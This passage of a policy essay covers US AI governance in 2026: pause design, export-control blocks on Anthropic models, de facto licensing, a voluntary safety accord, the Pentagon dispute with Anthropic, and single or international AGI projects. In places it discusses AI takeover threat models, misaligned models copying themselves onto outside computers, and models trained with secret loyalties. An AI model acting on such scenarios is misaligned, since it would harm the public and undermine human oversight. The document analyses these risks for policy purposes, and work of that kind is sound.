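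Expiry dates are more divisive. If a pause ended automatically after five years, officials could not keep their emergency powers forever, but AI development might resume before anyone had solved alignment. It would be better to keep the limit on training until the signatories agreed to lift it, but let powers to search buildings, question researchers and keep decisions secret lapse every two years unless each country's legislature renewed them. The renewal requirement would do little in China, where the legislature doesn't act independently of the Communist Party.

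Shared authority over restarting development would suit both people who worry more about AI takeover and people who worry more about human misuse. If ending the pause required the consent of several governments, and of Congress as well as the president, no single leader could restart development for personal advantage. Stopping has to be quicker, so one official might reasonably be able to order a short emergency halt, provided it applied to every company equally and a court or legislature had to approve any extension. An official who could halt only some companies could help a friendly one overtake its rivals.

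### Diplomacy up to December 2026

Governments have agreed on nothing close to either plan. The most concrete step came in September, when the White House used a state visit to announce a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei notes this with approval. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit training or let either side inspect the other's data centres.

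American experts disagree about what the talks should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo expects something closer to crisis management, in which the two governments define red lines. The hotline fits Triolo's crisis management better than McGuire's constraints on development.

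China would also need a reason to accept a lasting deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Plan S would give up the American lead and Plan A would shrink it, so both offer Beijing more than Amodei's plan does and are harder to win support for in Washington.

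American voters may be more willing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. The poll doesn't show that they would accept inspectors from China.

A crisis could make politicians act before diplomats are ready. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a president would make the critical decisions quickly, without years of preparation by a technical agency, and might commit the country to a path before any deal with China. The president's first orders might then settle who can lift a pause and how long the emergency powers last, unless Congress had already done so.

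## Government power to block AI models

The US government started blocking AI models in June 2026, without waiting for a pause or a new law. An official with the power to block dangerous models can also block safe ones to help a company loyal to the president, punish one that has criticised him, or reserve the strongest AI for the government. Outsiders would struggle to tell such an order from an honest one, because the evidence about a model's dangers is often secret.

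### The June order on early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had called off a signing event on 21 May because he disliked an earlier draft and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, as Newsday reported. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
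2. The developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it gives companies no new rights that they could enforce in court.

Some critics thought this was too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers might not take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government's tests could support a mandatory system, but that the order does not create one.

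### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

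The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and officials had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, as Just Security explains. The letter to Anthropic cited a provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

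It is unclear whether the law gives the government this power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply. The government's position also seems inconsistent with its rules on AI chips, which don't restrict Chinese companies from using the same chips remotely.

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly shown officials a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, and the officials worried that China might get access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, that other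 public models could find them too, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

A lawyer in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive because, if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials wanted to hurt a company they had been feuding with over the military use of Claude. The public facts fit both explanations. Officials could have sent the same letter out of either worry or spite, and they would not have had to justify it.

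Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department eased the block on Mythos 5 by dropping the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Both models were available again on 1 July.

### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

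Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people had been asking whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry. The restriction on OpenAI suggests a wider policy, which weakens the theory that officials only wanted revenge. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order to withdraw models already in use. OpenAI also agreed two weeks after seeing what the government could do to a competitor.

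In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. No law requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model, but a company that doesn't ask now risks an order to withdraw it. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August without publishing it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Conner points out that the public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect safety directly, because Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

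Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The free-market James Madison Institute, on the other side of politics, similarly worries that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and later restrict speech.

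The companies might not resist. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers can gain from a system built on official discretion, because they have access to the White House that smaller competitors lack. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. A company that depends on these favours has a reason to keep quiet if it sees the government misusing its models.

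Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who doubts that AI would seize power by force, has warned that classified testing could give the state a monopoly. The June order allows this. As Just Security notes, it doesn't define a trusted partner or set a deadline for giving anyone else the model, so the government and a developer could keep a model to themselves indefinitely. Developers would lose a lot of money by withholding a model, and GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks. But a large enough government contract could replace the lost sales, and the public might never learn that the model existed. The government would then have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider one of the main routes to a coup.

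### The September accord and the October task force

After the summer's break-outs, the administration still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance made clear on 29 September, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord that six companies signed that day calls for four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

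1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

A board committee could restrain a reckless or ambitious chief executive, so this design addresses both risks better than monitoring alone. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported.

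On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after the term he wants people to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*).

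The measures of 2026 do little about AI takeover. The June order covers hacking ability and early access, and the letter to Anthropic was about foreigners. Neither would stop an American company from training a misaligned model and letting it do AI research, which is how an AI takeover would most likely begin. The accord covers training and alignment, but only as a promise. The government therefore has the most power over the release of models, where it can do political favours, and almost none over how companies use them internally. The decision rule counts against this arrangement even for someone who fears AI takeover far more than human takeover.

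### Proposals for a legal power

The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block models under a defined process, though Lifland sees "many huge problems" with it and thinks only that it is better than trusting the companies. Anthropic took much the same position as Amodei on the day it lost its models. It supported a power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

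Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI wants companies to be required to report incidents. Arnold also wants Congress to define the government's response powers before the next serious incident.

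The administration objects to strong regulation because it could slow American companies down, but it still intervenes in the industry. Axios describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, calling it an "almost vibes-based system". RANE (2026) thinks the restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for unpredictable decisions by officials, so even people who mainly want speed have a reason to prefer a law.

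The lack of a law shouldn't reassure people who fear human takeover either, because a president with no statute to follow can already withdraw a model within hours. A law passed by Congress would limit that power as well as extend it.

### Testing the safeguards

Lawmakers could choose among several safeguards, and each has to work against both a reckless company and an abusive president.

If the government published its criteria, companies would know in advance what makes a model too dangerous. A reckless company could not claim ignorance, and a president would find it harder to treat similar models differently. In June, for example, Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government. With published criteria, officials would have had to explain why they blocked only Anthropic's models. But a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them,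 so the government should publish the procedure and the threshold and keep the test questions secret. A president could also write criteria that only a critic's model would fail, which is a reason for Congress or an independent body to set them.

If officials had to give written reasons for blocking a model, they would have to commit to claims that others can check, and a careless company would learn what to fix. If the evidence is classified, the company's lawyers and a judge could see all of it, and the public could see a summary. A dishonest official could still invent a plausible reason, so this safeguard depends on someone having the authority to reject the reasons given.

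A court could review the government's decision to block a model. A company now has few legal grounds for a challenge, because the June order creates no enforceable rights and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under that act from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional. Judges tend to defer to presidents on national security, but they could at least demand evidence and ask whether other companies had received the same treatment. A reckless company might use lawsuits to keep a dangerous model running, so a block should stay in force while the court considers it.

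Rules for blocking AI models could follow American censorship law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film was not protected speech, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue. Nobody yet knows whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the government little room to regulate open models. Timing matters more for open models because a court could rule too late for them to be withdrawn.

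Court review also depends on someone being able to sue. A blocked company will sue, but when officials let a friendly company release or use a dangerous model, there may be nobody who can. Such favouritism would worry people who fear AI takeover as much as it would worry those who fear the president.

An independent agency could help with both risks if it could block a model without the president's permission, and if the president needed its approval to block one for long. It would need its own technical staff to avoid depending on the AI companies for information. Formal independence may not be enough. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission as an independent agency, yet its chairman now helps lead a task force that answers to the White House. Fixed terms and members from both parties would help only if the president could not dismiss members who disagreed with him.

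Reports to Congress could expose a pattern of favouritism that no single case would reveal, though they would do little to stop a reckless company. They should cover requests as well as orders. The restriction on GPT-5.6 began as a request, so there was no order for a court to review. House members of both parties wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask for the legal and technical basis of its action against Anthropic, and several senators later asked about the framework, which stayed secret. A duty to report by a deadline would be harder to ignore than a letter, but it would still depend on members of Congress being willing to confront a president of their own party.

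Expiry dates raise the same problem for a block on a single model as for a pause. If a block had no expiry date, officials could keep a harmless model off the market just by doing nothing, but a company might wait a few weeks for a block to expire and then release a dangerous model unchanged. The law could set an expiry date and let a court or the agency renew the block for as long as the danger lasted.

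### Speed in an emergency

Some of these safeguards would take time that officials might not have, for example if a model was copying itself onto outside computers. For each step, the table gives a rough guess at the delay if officials had to complete it before blocking a model, and a quicker alternative.

| Safeguard | Delay if required first | Quicker alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None, if they already exist | Write them before an emergency |
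| Written reasons | Hours | Send a short statement at once and the evidence within days |
| Court review | Days to weeks | Hold a hearing within a week, with the block in force |
| Independent agency | Days | Let an official order a block of a few days, which the agency must confirm |
| Reports to Congress | Weeks, if Congress had to approve | Notify Congress within two days |
| Expiry date | None | Not needed |

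An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose each day of delay in an emergency adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of AI takeover, and a court takes five days to approve a block. Requiring approval first would then add 0.5 points to that chance. If the requirement also lowered the chance of human takeover by 0.3 points, it would be worthwhile only if human takeover was more than about 1.7 times as bad as AI takeover.

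Now suppose the court reviews the block after it takes effect, and that this lowers the chance of human takeover by 0.25 points. This review causes no delay, so it is worthwhile under any ranking. Requiring approval first would lower the chance of human takeover by only another 0.05 points and raise the chance of AI takeover by half a point. Only someone who thinks human takeover is more than ten times as bad as AI takeover should require approval first.

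The ranking matters more when lawmakers decide how long an official may block a model without anyone else's agreement. People who mainly fear AI takeover might accept 30 days, because evidence about a misaligned model can take weeks to gather. People who mainly fear misuse by the president might allow only three days, because a 30-day block in October could deny an opposition party the best AI until after an election.

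## Government use of AI and a single national project

A government can buy AI models as well as block them, and it could one day own them. As a customer, it may want to use a model in ways the developer considers dangerous. In early 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models. When the company refused, the department declared it a risk to national security.

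### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

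These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons alone. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

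Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. As the court later noted, these threats contradict each other, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential.

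Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

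### Two laws and two courts

The department had relied on two laws, each reviewed by a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising official views on AI. The court added that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

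The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because they thought the department had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's support for regulation.

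The California court stressed that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model it has delivered, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The appeals court pointed out that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic's training determines what each version refuses to do. Both points are correct. Anthropic could not sabotage an operation in progress, but any developer could shape its next model in ways that a buyer's tests might miss, as Lamerton and Roger's experiment with hidden loyalties suggests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the danger is a poor reason to exclude only one supplier. It is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly.

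Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its terms, because it lists manipulation beside "sabotage" and so covers only deceptive manipulation. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's wording pointed to a different kind of threat.

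On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the company. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

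Court review after the fact does little to protect a company if it takes six months, and Anthropic may win too late for the victory to matter much. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It described Anthropic's loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

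### Whether a company should set limits on a government

The best argument for the department is that voters choose who commands the army, and nobody elected Amodei. War also produces situations that no contract foresees, and a commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

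This argument should appeal to anyone who fears a takeover by company leaders. Anthropic's two limits protect the public, but another company could use the same kind of leverage for its own ends. For example, it might refuse to let a president it disliked use its models to defend an ally.

Anthropic's best argument is that limiting a contract to lawful uses no longer protects people as well as it did. Lawmakers wrote much of American surveillance law when watching people took a lot of work. A police force could follow one suspect, but following a million people would have required an enormous staff, some of whom would have objected or talked to reporters. With AI a few officials could do it, and each step might still be legal. A contract that allows all lawful uses would then allow this abuse.

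The government is right that a company shouldn't have the last word on how an elected government defends the country. But the department could have just ended the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The department also tried to cut Anthropic off from every other defence contractor, which gave those contractors a reason to fear refusing its demands. That should worry even people who think Anthropic's terms were unreasonable, because the next demand might be one that a supplier ought to refuse.

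Congress could write the limits on surveillance and weapons into law. They would then bind the president and every supplier, and voters could change them by electing a different Congress. The surveillance limit mostly protects against human takeover. The weapons limit also protects against AI takeover, because a misaligned model that already controlled weapons would not have to seize them. Someone who cares only about AI takeover therefore has a strong reason to support the weapons limit but little reason to support the surveillance limit.

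### Official rules and several suppliers

In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, let other branches oversee that use, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A principle might require two officials to approve any instruction to use force, and require the system to record every instruction. But an executive that wrote its own principles could ignore them, so oversight matters more. A congressional committee could read the records if it had security clearance and its own technical staff. It would also need access to models as good as the executive's, or it might not understand the records.

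The Department of War already wants several AI suppliers. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because any company might fall behind its competitors, and that military users had since tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Having several suppliers makes the department less dependent on any one company but doesn't restrain the department, because Hegseth ordered in January that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

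Using several suppliers could even make a coup easier. Suppose each supplier's model has an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the same would-be usurper. If a security force divides its work equally among three models instead of using one, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% to 27%. Davidson thinks a coup might succeed with a tenth of the machines if the others did nothing, so the third run by one compromised model could easily be enough.

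The result is very different if models from two suppliers have to approve every use of force, because the usurper would then need at least two compromised models, and the chance of that is under 3%. This requirement would probably be too slow for air defence, but a police force could usually manage it. It would also offer some protection against misaligned models, though less, because companies train their models in similar ways and might all make the same mistake.

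### One Western project

Merging all frontier AI development into a single state-led project would leave no independent suppliers. Hadshar and Davidson examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Their best guess is that centralisation would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain and think nobody should be confident that it would be good.

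The main attraction of a single national project is a slower pace. Western companies would no longer have to release models quickly to beat one another, although teams within the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this benefit is as large as it looks. Regulation could also slow competing companies down, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

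A single national project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. If it pooled the West's computing power, it might gain a larger lead and so be able to slow down later, when AI was most dangerous. But it might also be bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Katzke and Futerman warn that it might even attack the project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

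A single national project might improve security because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would be better at keeping AI from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal the models and would then want them even more. The government could instead require several companies to meet a high security standard, or help them meet it.

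Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and they give three reasons:

1. No competitor would have the expertise, or the motive, to expose wrongdoing. A secret loyalty would be easier to hide.
2. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models to the public. A single project could keep its best models to itself.
3. The project would work more closely with the government than several companies could, partly because there is only one president to work with.

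Careful design could reduce these dangers. The project might let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law might forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a single project would share its models only as long as its rules required, because it wouldn't need to sell them to survive, as competing companies do. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it was powerful enough.

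They considered it fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western companies. That premise now looks weaker, because by autumn 2026 the US government had obtained only a voluntary accord. The realistic alternative to a single project may therefore be several poorly regulated companies. The government's treatment of Anthropic has strengthened another premise by making it harder to believe that officials would respect a project's internal checks when they badly wanted something from it.

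### An international project

Several governments could own a project together. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. The paper tentatively argues that such a project is feasible and desirable, but says that many of the details are probably wrong.

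An international project, like a national one, would spare its members from racing one another. Unlike a national project, it would not be under a single president's control. The hardest question is whether to include China. A project of democracies might alarm Beijing as much as an American one would, but if China joined, the Communist Party would have a say in how the most powerful AI behaves. Any country that hosted the data centres could also use its army to seize them.

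### An order to a domestic security force

Suppose that after a terrorist attack the president tells the Department of Homeland Security to put AI agents in charge of surveillance and arrests. The agents combine camera footage, phone locations and social media posts, decide whom to detain, and tell officers where to go. The system's stated purpose is to find terrorists, but officials could just as easily use it to find the organisers of an opposition rally.

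Once AI agents are deployed in government, the president will need few people to carry out an order, and so few will be able to refuse or leak it, which makes the period before deployment the best time to refuse.

Under an arrangement like that of late 2026, with several companies and few rules, each company could refuse to supply its model, but the president would then turn to a competitor, as the Department of War did within months. Competition makes refusing easier because the country can manage without any one company, but for the same reason a single refusal does very little to stop the government. People under surveillance might not know about it and so could not go to court.

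If Congress had written a limit on mass surveillance into law, every company would have to refuse government requests that broke it, and the government could not lawfully punish them for refusing. A model that put the law above its orders might also refuse. The president would need Congress to change the law, so the protection would depend on how independent Congress was.

In a single national project, the director could refuse a president's order to misuse the AI, but a president with the power to appoint the director could choose a new one. Engineers could resign, though this would matter less if AI did most of the engineering. A charter that required Congress to approve any police use of the AI would give the project's staff a legal reason to delay it.

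If the treaty for an international project covered domestic policing, partner governments could object to how another member's police used the model. Most countries would resist giving foreigners a say over their police, so the treaty would probably leave policing out. Each member might then receive a copy of the model to use at home as it liked.

| Arrangement | Who could refuse | How the president could get around them |
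|---|---|---|
| Several companies, few rules | Each company, for its own model | Use another company, or threaten the one that refused |
| Several companies under a legal limit | Every company, with support from the courts | Persuade Congress to change the law, or ignore the courts |
| Single national project | The director and staff | Replace them |
| International project | Partner governments, if the treaty covers policing | Use a domestic copy, or seize the data centres |

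The power to refuse can also do harm. If the threat of terrorism were real, a delay of several weeks could lead to deaths, and some of the people refusing might be wrong about the law. Congress could reduce this risk by approving narrow uses in advance, such as searching camera footage for a named suspect with a judge's permission.

Someone who fears AI takeover would worry mainly that the same order had given misaligned agents control of an armed force. A single project might have had longer to test the agents, but any fault it missed would be present throughout the country. With three suppliers, it would be more likely that at least one model was faulty and less likely that all of them were.

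### Which arrangement each fear favours

Suppose a single national project would lower the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 7% and raise the chance of human takeover from 5% to 9%. The project would be worthwhile only if human takeover was less than three-quarters as bad as AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson don't expect a project to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much. If it lowered that risk by only one point and still raised the risk of human takeover by four, human takeover would have to be less than a quarter as bad. If China's response meant that the project raised both risks, the project would be a mistake under any ranking.

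People who mainly fear AI takeover have some reason to favour a single project, national or international, if they expect it to slow the AI race, but they should prefer several regulated companies if they think the project would make China speed up.

People who mainly fear their own government should prefer several companies under a legal limit and rank a project run by the president last. An international project might also suit them if they trusted the partner governments to stand up to the president.

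People who fear company leaders would prefer several closely matched companies to a single national project. But if one company pulled far ahead, a public project that answered to Congress could be safer than a private monopoly. Even then, the leading company's executives might end up running the project, as in Hadshar's story about Apex, which would give them the state's power as well as their own.

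Pooling the West's computing power may appeal to people who fear a Chinese takeover, but whether they should support it depends on what they expect China to do. If they expect China to merge its own projects faster, steal the results or move against Taiwan, several companies with strong security would be a better defence, because China could not stop American progress by sabotaging a single project.
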